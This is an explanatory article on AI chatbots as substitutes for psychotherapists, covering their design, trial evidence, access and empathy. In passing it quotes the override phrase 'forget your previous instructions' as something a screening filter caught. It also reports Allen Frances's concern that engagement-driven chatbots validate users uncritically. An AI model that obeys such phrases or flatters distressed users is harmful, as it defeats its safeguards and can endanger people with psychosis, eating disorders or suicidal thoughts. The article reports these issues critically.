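# AI chatbots as substitutes for psychotherapists: empathy, bias, personalisation and the trial evidence

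## What a therapy chatbot is and how it is tested

A therapy chatbot is a computer program that talks with people about their psychological problems, usually in writing, and tries to ease them with methods borrowed from psychotherapy. The first program to play a therapist dates from the 1960s, and for decades afterwards such programs chose their replies from lines that people had written in advance. Since about 2020, developers have moved to large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and write a reply by predicting what comes next. People also use general assistants such as ChatGPT for therapy, which run on LLMs but were not designed for that purpose. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (Diel, Weber and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 812 patients at a German psychotherapy clinic, of whom 245 (30%) had consulted an AI chatbot about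 their mental health.

### The parts of a course of therapy

Most developers of therapy chatbots have based them on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), one of many schools of psychotherapy. CBT is a structured therapy that uses discussion and exercises to work on unhelpful thoughts and behaviour. For example, a patient might be a man who has felt low since he changed jobs, has stopped seeing friends and believes his new colleagues think he is stupid.

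His therapist begins with an assessment, asking what the symptoms are, when they began, how far they disrupt his life and whether he has thought of killing himself. The therapist uses the answers to build a case formulation, a working explanation of what causes and maintains this patient's problems. The therapist might conclude that a harsh remark in his first week revived an old belief that he is not bright. On this account, he now keeps quiet in meetings and eats alone, so he never hears anything that would contradict the belief, and the loneliness lowers his mood further. A second patient with identical symptoms but a different formulation would get different treatment. Trainers assess this skill directly. Candidates for certification by the Beck Institute, an American training centre for CBT, submit a written formulation of a real client's case as well as a recorded session (*Work Sample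 Guide for Certification*, 2022). The *Collaborative Case Conceptualization Rating Scale Coding Manual* (Padesky, Kuyken and Dudley, 2011) covers a rating scale devoted to the skill.

Im and Woo (2025), in *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, single out two CBT techniques. In cognitive restructuring, the patient writes down a thought ("they all think I'm stupid"), weighs the evidence for and against it, and works out a fairer version. In behavioural activation, the patient plans activities that used to bring pleasure or a sense of achievement, because withdrawal worsens low mood. Patients do much of this as homework, so CBT depends on the therapist remembering the previous session. The scoring form by Miller (2022), in *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale-Revised*, begins with items on whether the therapist made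 a link to that session, asked about important events since then and went over the homework.

The therapeutic alliance is the bond between patient and therapist, together with their agreement on goals and tasks. Researchers measure it by questionnaire. In *Relationships Among Patients' Interpersonal Behaviors in Sessions, Therapist Competence*, for instance, patients and therapists both rated eleven statements about their collaboration at every session. Chatbot researchers give users similar questionnaires about the program instead of a therapist.

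The therapist also watches for danger throughout treatment. If the man says in week five that his family would be better off without him, the therapist drops the plan for the day, asks directly about suicide, and may agree on a safety plan with him or call for emergency help.

### From ELIZA to Therabot

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote the first chatbot and described it in *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966). The program scanned each typed sentence for keywords, some of which took priority over others. Each keyword had templates for taking a sentence apart and rules for putting it back together. One rule turned any sentence of the form "I am BLAH" into "How long have you been BLAH", whatever BLAH stood for. For example, "I am very unhappy these days" produced "How long have you been very unhappy these days?"

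In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, a woman types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here", and ELIZA prints "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE", only swapping the pronouns. Later she types the single word "Bullies", and ELIZA prints a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come. Her input contained no keyword, so ELIZA brought back something it had put together earlier, which makes the question look perceptive. It did this only under certain conditions, and otherwise responded to input without a keyword by printing an empty stock remark.

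Weizenbaum gave the program the role of a therapist because patients assume that a therapist's questions have a purpose. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient does not think the psychiatrist is ignorant of boats. The user thus supplied the understanding that the program lacked. The therapist role was in a separate script, which anyone could replace without changing the program. *ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers found the original code in Weizenbaum's papers at MIT in 2021 and got it running again in December 2024.

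Woebot, founded in 2017, delivered CBT exercises. It was a rule-based chatbot, meaning it used fixed rules to pick prewritten replies. Woebot Health, the company behind it, says staff writers wrote every line and clinicians reviewed them. The conversation followed a very large decision tree, and small language-processing programs sorted what the user typed to choose the next branch. Should This Exist?'s *Woebot, the virtual therapist* describes how the chatbot opened with a few ground rules and then asked how the user was feeling. Wysa, another CBT app, started out in much the same way. Clinicians can read everything a rule-based chatbot could say before anyone uses it, but its writers have to anticipate what users will type. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* (Golden and Aboujaoude, 2026) notes that these chatbots often failed to handle long or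 emotionally complex messages. Wysa has since become a hybrid by adding generative AI within a rule-based framework. Woebot's makers withdrew their app in 2025.

Therabot does not use a decision tree. Researchers at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire began work on it in 2019 and later tested it in a randomised trial. They further trained an LLM on dialogues between therapist and patient. Psychiatric News (2025) reports that these dialogues simulated CBT sessions and came from a team including a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that development took over 100,000 hours of human work. Michael Heinz, the psychiatrist who led the trial, describes the trade-off in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025): "patients can say anything to it, and it can say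 anything back." If a user reports feeling nervous and overwhelmed, Therabot might suggest stepping back and asking why. If it detects suicidal thoughts, it shows a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line.

### How an LLM chatbot composes a reply

When a user types "I shouted at my sister again. I'm a terrible person" into a chatbot designed for therapy, other programs may screen the message before the LLM receives it. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of one such system, an experimental version of Woebot that used LLMs. One program looked for messages in which users showed a clear intention to harm themselves or others, or said they had recently done so. Messages it flagged never reached the LLM, and the user could open a list of helplines.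 Another program caught gibberish, unrelated questions and commands such as "forget your previous instructions".

The software then assembles one long text for the model to continue. This text begins with the developer's instructions, which serve roughly the same purpose for an LLM as the script did for ELIZA. In *Aligning large language models for cognitive behavioral therapy*, they consisted of a therapist's persona, explanations and examples of CBT techniques, and a description of preferred behaviour. With these instructions, the model asked more relevant questions and offered fewer solutions. Users can write instructions too. The magazine of the British counselling association BACP reprints one prompt in circulation, which tells ChatGPT to act as an experienced therapist, avoid lists and end every response with a question.

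The system adds whatever it has stored about the user below the instructions. *A Prompt Engineering Framework for Large Language Model–Based Mental Health Chatbots* (Boit and Patil, 2025) proposes a design in which a database holds each user's current state, and the software also looks up relevant passages on established therapies for the model to use. Not every chatbot stores information about its users. People who had used general assistants for support complained to a researcher quoted by BACP that they had to start from scratch in each new session.

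The conversation so far follows the stored notes, and the new message comes last. The LLM retains nothing between replies. It can refer to the user's quarrel with their sister last Tuesday only if the software includes a record of it in the text.

The model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates how likely each possible next token is, the software selects one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. This procedure does not require a case formulation. A developer can instruct the model to write one and keep it on file, but without that instruction the chatbot generates its reply directly from the conversation.

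The last step is to check the draft. In the Woebot system, the prompt already prohibited diagnoses and medical advice. A content filter then looked for hateful, sexually violent or self-harm language, and further rules tested the draft's format and compared its words with a banned list. Campellone and colleagues, all employees of Woebot Health, ran the system for two weeks in 2023 with 81 adults, while another 79 used the rule-based version. Staff then read all 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke the rules, but they disliked four. In one case, a user had said only that they felt hungover, and the program replied that this "can mean having a good time and creating memories". A filter that looks for banned words and harmful language would not stop a cheerful remark about drinking, but a therapist would have reason to.

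Users confirmed that the generative, LLM-based version had correctly identified their problem in 98% of cases, compared with 69% for the rule-based version. Yet the two groups reported similar satisfaction and a similar bond with the program. The trial was too small and short to support firm conclusions, and its models predate GPT-4.

### Purpose-built and general-purpose chatbots

A purpose-built therapy chatbot is designed, instructed or trained to deliver psychological treatment. A general-purpose chatbot is made for any task, though people also use it for emotional support. Both can run on the same LLM, so the model alone does not determine which kind a chatbot is. In *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, researchers in China gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant detailed CBT instructions and let participants use it only at scheduled session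 times. The study therefore tested a purpose-built chatbot, although the underlying model was general-purpose.

A therapist's title in a chatbot's name doesn't show whether the chatbot has been clinically tested. Golden and Aboujaoude mention a persona named "Licensed CBT Therapist" on the companion site Character.ai, with nearly 20 million reported chats. Anyone can write such a persona in a few minutes.

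The distinction matters because a study's results apply to the whole system tested: the model, its instructions, its memory and its filters. ChatGPT has had none of Therabot's training on therapy dialogues, so a good result for Therabot is weak evidence about ChatGPT, and a dangerous answer from ChatGPT is equally weak evidence about Therabot. *From promise to practice* adds that a general model may have extensive clinical knowledge and still respond unsafely or inconsistently. Companies also replace their models often, so a published result may describe a system that no longer exists.

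### How researchers measure improvement

Most trials rely on short questionnaires that patients fill in themselves. The PHQ-9 measures depression with nine questions about the past two weeks, each scored from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 27. The GAD-7 does the same for anxiety with seven questions and a maximum of 21. Higher scores mean worse symptoms. Some chatbots now ask users these questions directly. Golden and Aboujaoude point out that researchers validated the questionnaires with fixed wording in a fixed order, but an LLM may paraphrase or rearrange the questions, so the resulting score may not mean the same thing.

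A participant's score can fall even if the chatbot did nothing, because people tend to join a trial when they feel particularly bad and many would have improved anyway. Researchers therefore assign participants at random to the chatbot or to a comparison group, so that the groups differ at the start only by chance. The simplest comparison is a waiting-list control, a group that gets no treatment until the trial ends. It accounts for natural recovery, but it can't separate the effect of the chatbot's content from the effect of expecting to feel better and receiving attention.

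An active control gives the comparison group something to do. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* compared the LLM app Limbic Care with a digital workbook. A trial of the Chinese chatbot XiaoE, which Im and Woo include in their review, compared it with both an e-book and a chatbot that offered no therapy. If XiaoE outperforms the other chatbot, chatting alone cannot explain the difference.

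To compare results across questionnaires, researchers convert them into a standardised effect size, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread):

d = (average of control group − average of chatbot group) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose two groups both start with an average PHQ-9 score of 15. After eight weeks, the chatbot group averages 9 and the waiting list 12, with a standard deviation of 6. Then d = (12 − 9) ÷ 6 = 0.5, which by convention is a medium effect (0.2 is small, 0.8 large). A press release could accurately report a 40% drop in symptoms among chatbot users, but people on the waiting list improved by half as much with no treatment. The value of d also depends on how much scores vary between patients. If the trial had admitted only patients of similar severity, the standard deviation might have been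 4, and the same three-point difference would have given d = 0.75.

To show that a chatbot can replace a therapist, a trial must compare it with a therapist rather than a waiting list, and test whether it is worse by an amount that matters. Researchers fix that amount, called the non-inferiority margin, before the trial begins. Suppose they choose 2 points on the PHQ-9, and the chatbot's patients end up 0.5 points worse off than the therapist's. Chance makes this figure uncertain, so they calculate a range of plausible values, which might run from 0.8 points better to 1.8 points worse. Because the whole range stays within the margin, the chatbot is non-inferior. With a quarter as many patients, the range would be twice as wide, from 2.1 points better to 3.1 points worse, and the trial could not rule out a disadvantage larger than the margin. Researchers might still report "no significant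 difference", which readers easily mistake for equivalence. The margin can also be too lax. If therapy itself beats no treatment by 3 points, a chatbot that works no better than no treatment could pass with a margin of 3.

### How experts score the sessions

Questionnaires record how patients feel afterwards, but not what the chatbot did. To assess that, researchers use the scales on which experts rate human therapists. The best known in CBT is the *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS)* (Young and Beck, 1980). It has eleven items, each marked from 0 to 6, and raters may work from a transcript, which suits a text chatbot. For interpersonal skill, Beck Institute's *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS)* (2021) gives 0 to a therapist who seems hostile or demeaning, and 6 to one who shows warmth and professionalism "appropriate for this particular patient in this session". Clinical trials conventionally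 require a total of at least 40 out of 66. A revised British version has twelve items, and the Newcastle Cognitive Therapy Centre sets the minimum score at 36 out of 72.

These scores are less reliable than they look. In *Relationships between clinician-level attributes and fidelity-consistent and fidelity-inconsistent modifications*, trained raters who scored the same 15 sessions agreed 93% of the time on whether a therapist had reached 40, but their agreement on the scores themselves was only 0.61, where 1 would be perfect. *Therapist competence, therapy quality, and therapist training* calls agreement between raters less than satisfactory and the validity of the scales an even harder problem. Young and Beck's *Cognitive Therapy Scale Rating Manual* (1980) warns of a "halo effect", in which a rater who likes a therapist marks every item up. Chatbots that write fluent, kindly prose seem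 well placed to benefit from this effect.

Researchers sometimes test therapy chatbots with other programs playing the patients. In *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, clinical experts rated 48 sessions between a chatbot and artificial users. Safety scored highest, at 5.90 out of 6, and therapeutic rapport scored 4.12. The researchers had written suicidality into the severely depressed artificial users, but none of them disclosed it and the chatbot's crisis procedure never started, so the safety ratings cover only conversations in which no emergency came up.

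## The case for replacing therapists

When people say that a chatbot could replace a therapist, they may mean any of three things. The man who has felt low since he changed jobs might talk to a chatbot even though a therapist is available. He might use one because he can't find or afford a therapist, and would otherwise get no care at all. Or he might keep his therapist and use a chatbot for part of the work, such as the exercises between sessions. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a chatbot could be much worse than his therapist and still much better than nothing.

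Only a non-inferiority trial against therapists, in similar patients, could justify replacing a therapist whom a patient could have seen. If the alternative is no care, a waiting-list control is a fair comparison, but researchers also have to count harms and check that users really would have gone without care. If the chatbot draws people away from available therapists, the waiting list is the wrong comparison, however well the chatbot does against it. If therapists and chatbots are to share the work, a trial should compare therapists who have the chatbot with therapists who don't, and count the hours it saves them. Good results for a chatbot working alone would not show that sharing is safe, because handing work over has its own risks. For example, a therapist who doesn't read what her patient typed to the chatbot may miss an important remark.

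### The shortage of care

According to the World Health Organization's *World mental health today* (2025), more than a billion people had a mental disorder in 2021, and the median member state has 13.5 mental health workers of all kinds per 100,000 people. The median is 67 in high-income countries and little more than one in low-income countries.

About 4% of people worldwide have a depressive disorder, so a population of 100,000 would include about 4,000 people with one, or about 300 for each mental health worker. Giving each of them eight sessions would take nearly 2,400 hours, more than a full working year, leaving no time for anyone with anxiety, psychosis or an addiction. In a low-income country, each worker would have well over 3,000 people with depression.

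Few people get even those eight sessions. WHO cites an estimate that 9% of people with depression received minimally adequate treatment in 2021, defined as either eight sessions of psychotherapy or a month of medication with four visits to a doctor. In high-income countries the figure was still only 27%, although the same arithmetic gives them about 60 people with depression per worker, so staff numbers can't be the whole explanation there. Cost, uneven distribution of staff and reluctance to ask for help presumably account for much of the rest.

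Chatbots look attractive against this background because they can hold more conversations without more staff. WHO doesn't expect specialists to close the gap alone. It recommends training community workers to counsel people, supporting self-help and making better use of digital technology.

But part of the gap is among people whom even enthusiasts would keep away from chatbots. WHO estimates that only 29% of people with psychosis receive mental health care, and only 12% in low-income countries. *The Unproven Cure*, a post on the blog SmarterArticles (2026), makes a similar point about England. It cites official statistics showing that the median service in NHS Talking Therapies, the state programme for anxiety and depression, starts treatment 21 days after referral. According to the post, access is worst in children's services and for people with severe, lasting illness. If that is right,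 the argument from scarcity is weakest in England for the adults with milder problems whom chatbots seem to suit best.

### Who already uses chatbots, and why

KFF (2026), an American health-policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults and found that 16% had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year, rising to 28% among those under 30. Much of this was looking things up. Only 9% of all adults had talked through personal concerns as they might with a companion, which is closer to therapy. KPRC's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026) reports on a *JAMA Pediatrics* study in which 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had sought mental health advice from a chatbot. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* collects higher estimates for adults, including 24% in the United States, 28% in Australia and 37% in the United Kingdom, but notes that robust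 data do not exist yet. The gap between 16% and 24% for US adults suggests how rough these figures are.

In Diel and colleagues' survey at the German psychotherapy clinic, 27% of patients who had never had psychotherapy had consulted a chatbot about their mental health, compared with 30% of those treated in the past and 32% of those currently in therapy. These small differences could easily be due to chance. If patients mainly used chatbots as a substitute for missing care, use should have been highest among those who had never had therapy. However, everyone in the sample had come to a clinic, so the survey missed people who turned to a chatbot and never looked for a therapist.

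For many people, chatbots supplement therapy. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, 42% of the chatbot users surveyed were in psychological treatment, and 64% of those had not told their therapist about the chatbot.

They mostly use general-purpose chatbots rather than ones built for therapy. Of the users at the German clinic, 62% named ChatGPT (which the questionnaire gave as its example) and hardly anyone named a product designed for mental health. They used chatbots to think through quarrels, calm themselves during panic attacks and understand a diagnosis. One patient with bulimia was using a chatbot to lose weight, which a therapist would want to know about.

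For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) asked 20 British adults with conditions such as depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder why they had turned to LLMs. Participants repeatedly mentioned speed. One woman faced a wait of four months or more for professional help during a family conflict, and had nobody else to talk to. Others liked being able to open an app on the sofa or at work without an appointment. In the KFF poll, 65% of people who had used AI for health advice gave quick information or support as a major reason, and 19% said they could not afford to see a provider, rising to 32% of those with household incomes below $40,000. These answers cover physical as well as mental health.

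Several of Purohit and Heuer's interviewees also found it easier to be frank with a program. A 23-year-old man was willing to tell ChatGPT things he had withheld from his therapist. Another man talked to Microsoft's Copilot about sexual anxiety, which he found hard to raise even with a doctor. A woman with post-traumatic stress disorder did not want to lean on her friends. Some preferred typing to speaking because they could choose their words and steer the conversation. Purohit and Heuer are wary of this steering and call it an "illusion of control", since a distressed person may avoid what most needs discussion.

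Frankness matters because a therapist can work only with what the patient reveals. But frankness with a chatbot is less valuable if the user confides in no one else. According to KPRC, nearly two-thirds of the young Americans who had asked chatbots for mental health advice never told anyone.

The evidence on using chatbots in emergencies is discouraging, although that is when their constant availability should appeal most. Several of the British interviewees said they would want a human if they were suicidal or in despair. But among the German patients, 121 of the 197 users who answered the question had turned to a chatbot in what they considered a personal crisis, and two-thirds of those 121 found it unhelpful. One had talked to a chatbot while planning a suicide attempt, "to have someone to talk to". The two groups are not directly comparable, because Purohit and Heuer excluded people with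 schizophrenia or bipolar disorder and recruited only people who had used an LLM for support in the past week, which left out anyone who had tried one and given up.

### The uneven quality of human therapy

Advocates also argue that critics compare chatbots with an ideal therapist whom few patients ever meet. One of the British interviewees described his therapist as a "cold fish" who never smiled, and found ChatGPT friendlier. Many patients are not offered therapy at all. In WHO's survey, 80% of high-income countries reported providing medication for mental health conditions in primary care, but only 30% reported providing psychosocial interventions, which include talking treatments. For a patient who sees a family doctor about depression, the realistic alternative to a chatbot may be medication.

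This is a good argument about which comparison to make, but it doesn't show that chatbots are better, because they also vary in quality. And while a poor therapist fails only their own patients, a fault in a popular chatbot can affect everyone who uses it until the company finds and fixes it.

### Allen Frances's prediction

In *Warning*, the psychiatrist Allen Frances (2025) predicts with alarm that chatbots will soon dominate psychotherapy. Frances chaired the task force behind the fourth edition of the DSM, the American manual of mental disorders. He thought the early chatbot ELIZA was dim-witted when he tried it in the late 1960s, but he judged all the chatbot therapy sessions he has reviewed recently to be good, and some to be brilliant.

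Frances lists most of the benefits that users mention, including low cost, constant availability and freedom from judgement, and adds some of his own. A chatbot can draw on techniques from more than 50 schools of therapy whose human followers seldom cooperate. Trainees can practise on simulated patients without harming real ones. If almost everyone consults a chatbot, having therapy will no longer carry a stigma. Frances also says chatbots never forget a session, but this is true only of those that store past conversations.

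Frances thinks the dangers come largely from the same qualities. Companies design chatbots to keep users engaged, so the chatbots tend to validate what users say. That comforts someone with an everyday problem but can seriously harm someone with psychosis, mania, an eating disorder or thoughts of suicide. People may come to prefer a chatbot that is always supportive to friends who are sometimes annoying. Companies could exploit users' confidences to sell them things, including psychiatric drugs. Frances also thinks the large online therapy firms can use transcripts of their therapists' sessions to train the chatbots that will replace those therapists.

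He therefore expects human therapists to lose most of the healthier patients. He advises them to retrain for severe and unusual conditions, for children and old people, for emergencies, for hospitals and prisons, and for family and group therapy.

Frances says his opinions rest mostly on intuition and experience. He forecasts a market in which patients with milder problems choose chatbots because they are cheap and convenient, and companies with enormous resources supply them. That could happen even if chatbots were clearly worse than therapists, so it would not prove that they are equal.

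The evidence on use supports him only in part. Many people consult chatbots, but mainly general-purpose ones, and often alongside a therapist. The public also has doubts. *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reports a June 2026 Pew survey of 3,488 American adults, in which 36% thought chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for depression, and 17% thought the opposite. Younger adults were largely pessimistic too, according to *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Pew Research Center, 2026). This is weak evidence against the forecast, because people use things they disapprove of.

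A harder problem with giving mild cases to chatbots and severe ones to people is that somebody has to tell them apart, and keep doing so. The man with the new job looked like a mild case until week five, when he said his family would be better off without him. Unless a clinician stays involved, chatbots that take over the routine work also take over much of the monitoring for danger.

### When AI therapy would count as comparable

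Some researchers and companies have gone further than Frances and suggested that AI therapy may already match human therapy. Nick Kabrel, a psychologist at the University of Zurich, thinks this is premature. In *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?*, Kabrel (2025) argues that a chatbot would not be interchangeable with a therapist even if it reduced symptoms as much, and he proposes eleven criteria for judging when the two are comparable.

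Three of the changes Kabrel wants concern how researchers run trials. The first is to compare chatbots directly with therapists, preferably with a non-inferiority design. The second is to recruit patients from ordinary clinics, because people who answer social media advertisements are already motivated and seldom in crisis. The third is to control for expectation, for example with a chatbot that converses without providing therapy, because a fluent program may lead participants to expect a great deal.

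Kabrel asks for three more things, all concerning what treatment achieves. Most chatbot trials stop after six to eight weeks, and he wants at least six to twelve months of follow-up to see whether patients relapse. He also wants evidence that a chatbot can help people change through the therapeutic relationship itself, including by repairing it after a misunderstanding or a burst of anger at the therapist. Finally, he wants to see changes beyond symptoms, such as the ability to form lasting friendships or come to terms with a painful past.

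The other five are about practice. Users have to keep using the chatbot outside a trial, and clinics have to be able to fit it into their work. The chatbot has to serve people who come in a crisis, for long-term change or just for information. It must be safe for severe and complicated cases. It also needs safeguards equivalent to those around a licensed professional: privacy, a route to human help, and someone who is accountable for mistakes.

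Kabrel's scorecard is somewhat generous to human therapy. Kabrel credits therapists with meeting the standard for blinded trials, but patients who talk to a therapist every week know they are getting therapy. Kabrel also credits human therapy with deep personal change because some patients achieve it, while conceding that not all do. And the standards on the list are those for a very broad claim. Someone with mild depression who wants eight weeks of CBT doesn't need proof that the chatbot could also treat a personality disorder. Kabrel allows for this by suggesting that developers could present chatbots, and researchers could test them, as tools for managing symptoms in limited conditions.

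His demand for direct comparison is much harder to dismiss, at least for anyone who would send a patient to a chatbot when a therapist is available. It carries little weight when the patient would otherwise get no help. A self-help book would also fail most of the eleven criteria, but that is no reason to take it away from someone on a waiting list.

### A cheaper tier of care

The main objection to the argument from access is political. If a chatbot costs almost nothing, insurers and governments may decide it is good enough for people who can't pay for anything else. Richer patients would keep their therapists, and the shortage that was supposed to justify chatbots as a stopgap would become permanent. Frances expects companies to win contracts by charging much less than therapists can accept, which would force therapists out of most markets.

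There are already signs of such a division. In the KFF poll, 30% of uninsured American adults had used AI for mental health advice, compared with 14% of the insured. Age explains some of this, since young adults are more likely to lack insurance and to use AI. But income also affects the reasons people give, as the figures on cost show.

Defenders of chatbots reply that the lower tier already exists, and people in it get no care. PAHO's *Over a billion people living with mental health conditions* reports that low-income countries spend as little as $0.04 per person on mental health, while high-income countries spend up to $65. Median government spending on mental health has stayed at 2% of health budgets since 2017, so governments were neglecting it years before the public had LLM chatbots that could serve as an excuse.

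Slingshot AI withdrew Ash, its free, purpose-built well-being chatbot, from the UK in January 2026 because of uncertainty over regulation. In *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)*, Stamatis, Kruzan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 393 former users in February and March. When asked for their main source of support since the withdrawal, 27% named general-purpose AI and 26% said they had none. Only 8% named a private therapist and 5% the National Health Service. Those who had moved to general-purpose AI mostly chose it for instant access (78%) and cost (74%), while only 18.5% chose it because it felt more helpful.

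On these figures, taking away a purpose-built chatbot sends few people to a therapist and many to a chatbot without its safeguards. But the survey has serious weaknesses. Four of its five authors worked for Slingshot AI. Only 5% of the people invited took part, and they had used Ash more than those who didn't. The survey closed within about two months of the withdrawal, so someone referred to a therapist in January might still have been waiting. It can't show whether some users would have looked for a therapist had Ash never existed.

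The reply also works less well where the need is greatest. WHO reports that 27% of people in low-income countries were online in 2024, compared with 93% in high-income countries, and warns that heavy reliance on digital services could exclude some of the most vulnerable. Chatbots might then create a three-tier system in which some people have therapists, others have chatbots, and those without internet access still have nothing.

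Chatbots could also add to the damage done by past neglect. A government that already spends 2% may be the most tempted by a cheap substitute, and some recent progress could be lost. Health Policy Watch's *WHO's latest data reveals a billion people worldwide* reports that Daniel Chisholm, a mental health specialist at WHO, sees "pretty modest" gains in the number of specialised staff. User surveys can't show whether chatbots will slow those gains. Researchers would need staffing and budget records from health services before and after they adopted a chatbot, and from similar services that did not. Meanwhile, a health service could limit the risk by guaranteeing a human therapist, within a fixed time, to anyone who doesn't improve with the chatbot, but it would have to pay for enough therapists to do so.

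## Whether a program can empathise, and whether a patient needs it to

The argument from scarcity works only if a chatbot can do at least part of what a therapist does. Many critics doubt this because they think a program has no empathy. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* covered 101 articles, 29 of which raised empathy or the lack of a human presence. The objection also relies on a second claim, that therapy doesn't work properly without empathy, which someone could reject even if they agree that a program can't empathise.

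### The parts of empathy

Psychologists disagree about what empathy is. "Everybody comes up with a definition, but nobody agrees," the psychologist Mark Davis says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* (2026). *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (Rubin, Arnon and colleagues, 2024) divides empathy into three parts, as many researchers do. Cognitive empathy means recognising and understanding what another person feels. Emotional empathy means sharing the feeling while remaining aware that it is the other person's. Motivational empathy means concern for the person's welfare and a readiness to act on it.

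Suppose the man who has felt low since he changed jobs mentions, with a laugh, that he ate lunch in his car again. His therapist shows cognitive empathy if she realises that he is ashamed of it, emotional empathy if she feels a little of that shame herself, and motivational empathy if she worries about him enough to drop her plan for the session and ask about it.

LLMs do best at understanding. Yirmiya and Fonagy, in *Mentalizing Without a Mind* (2025), report that AI has matched or outperformed people on various tests of inferring what others think and feel. When researchers asked ChatGPT to respond to emotional scenarios as a person with borderline personality disorder would, its answers showed the intense emotion and fear of abandonment typical of the disorder. Yirmiya and Fonagy add that AI still has difficulty with subtle mental states, especially painful ones. A text chatbot also receives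 only what the user types, so it would miss the man's laugh.

In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026), Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, uses the wisdom of crowds to explain how a program without feelings can write such sympathetic replies. At a livestock fair in 1906, the statistician Francis Galton collected hundreds of guesses at an animal's weight, and their average was remarkably close to the truth because individual errors cancelled out. An LLM has learned from countless people's attempts to comfort each other, and its replies similarly lack the clumsiness of any one person's. On this account, users receive a blend of empathy that came from people rather than from the program.

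Empathy can also mean sharing a feeling, but an LLM does not need to feel anything to compose a reply. Philosophers have not settled whether a machine could ever have feelings, but there is no good evidence that today's chatbots do. Rubin and colleagues conclude that when a chatbot says it shares someone's sorrow, the claim is untrue, even if the reply is well written.

Motivational empathy is harder to classify because it involves both a feeling and an action. When Therabot shows its emergency button, it does something a concerned person would do, but it does so because its developers, who have never met the user, decided that it should. Novakovic (2025), in *Does your therapy bot really care about you?*, quotes a user who said of a chatbot that "he checks in on me more than my friends and family do". She warns that people may mistake automated prompts designed to keep them using an app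 for concern.

Some of the disagreement is only about what "empathy" means. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* points out that health care usually defines it as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. AI could plausibly meet that definition, and people who say it can't empathise because it can't feel are using a stricter one. This is a fair point about how the word is used, but it doesn't settle whether patients need what the health-care definition leaves out.

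### Why a chatbot's empathy might be worth less

Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, became an early opponent of automated therapy. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he criticised psychiatrists who hoped a computer might one day treat hundreds of patients an hour. He argued that some roles, including therapist and judge, require respect and understanding between people. In his view, such understanding comes from living a human life, so a computer's intelligence will always be foreign to human concerns. He concluded that people should not give those roles to computers, even if computers turn out to be able to perform them.

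Weizenbaum's conclusion is about what people ought to do, so neither a better chatbot nor a successful trial could refute it. But the conclusion is uncomfortable when a patient would otherwise get no help, since it rules out a chatbot even if the chatbot would relieve her depression. It also treats therapy as a single role, although helping someone fill in a thought record seems to demand less shared humanity than sitting with them after a bereavement. *Why care resists coding* defends a narrower position. It objects mainly to AI that replaces clinicians in dealing with patients, on the grounds that such a system has no experience of its own and is not answerable to the patient. It accepts that AI may be compatible with good care when it assists clinicians who remain answerable.

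*In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (2021), by the philosopher Carlos Montemayor, the psychiatrist Jodi Halpern and the philosopher Abrol Fairweather, argues that AI can't empathise at all. It begins with how empathy helps medical patients. Patients tend to drop hints, such as saying anxiously that a headache "just kept coming back", and give the full story only if the doctor seems to respond to the emotion. They are more likely to follow treatment if they trust the doctor, and they trust a doctor who seems worried when they describe something worrying. Cancer patients who felt that their doctor empathised with them when discussing the diagnosis coped better afterwards.

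Montemayor and colleagues argue that in each case the patient benefits from feeling that the clinician is responding emotionally at that moment. She does this by imagining how the situation feels to this particular person, guided by her own emotional response. She doesn't infer that a patient is sad by observing his slumped posture and recalling that she slumps when sad. An AI system can only make inferences of that sort, they argue, so it does not empathise.

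Their case is weakest in their reply to an objection, where they deny that it depends on whether a machine could be conscious. They say that the person giving empathy "needs no qualitative states" (felt experiences), but must follow the patient's shifting emotions attentively and want to help. The argument therefore rests on motivation. Without a wish to help, they say, AI can help only by accident. But a calculator doesn't get sums right by accident, even though it has no wish to. If developers trained a chatbot to respond helpfully to distress and tested that it did, its good replies would not be accidental either. Also, the medical findings compare human clinicians with each other, so they can't show how patients would respond to a program that followed their emotions equally well.

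Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argues in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023) that people have limited time and emotional energy, so by giving you some of it they show that you matter to them. A chatbot gives up nothing and would respond as warmly to anyone, so its warmth doesn't show that you matter. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) adds that someone who makes an effort for you now is likely to be there when you need help again. *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (Perry, 2026) reports experiments in which people's trust strongly depended on how much human effort they thought had gone into a response.

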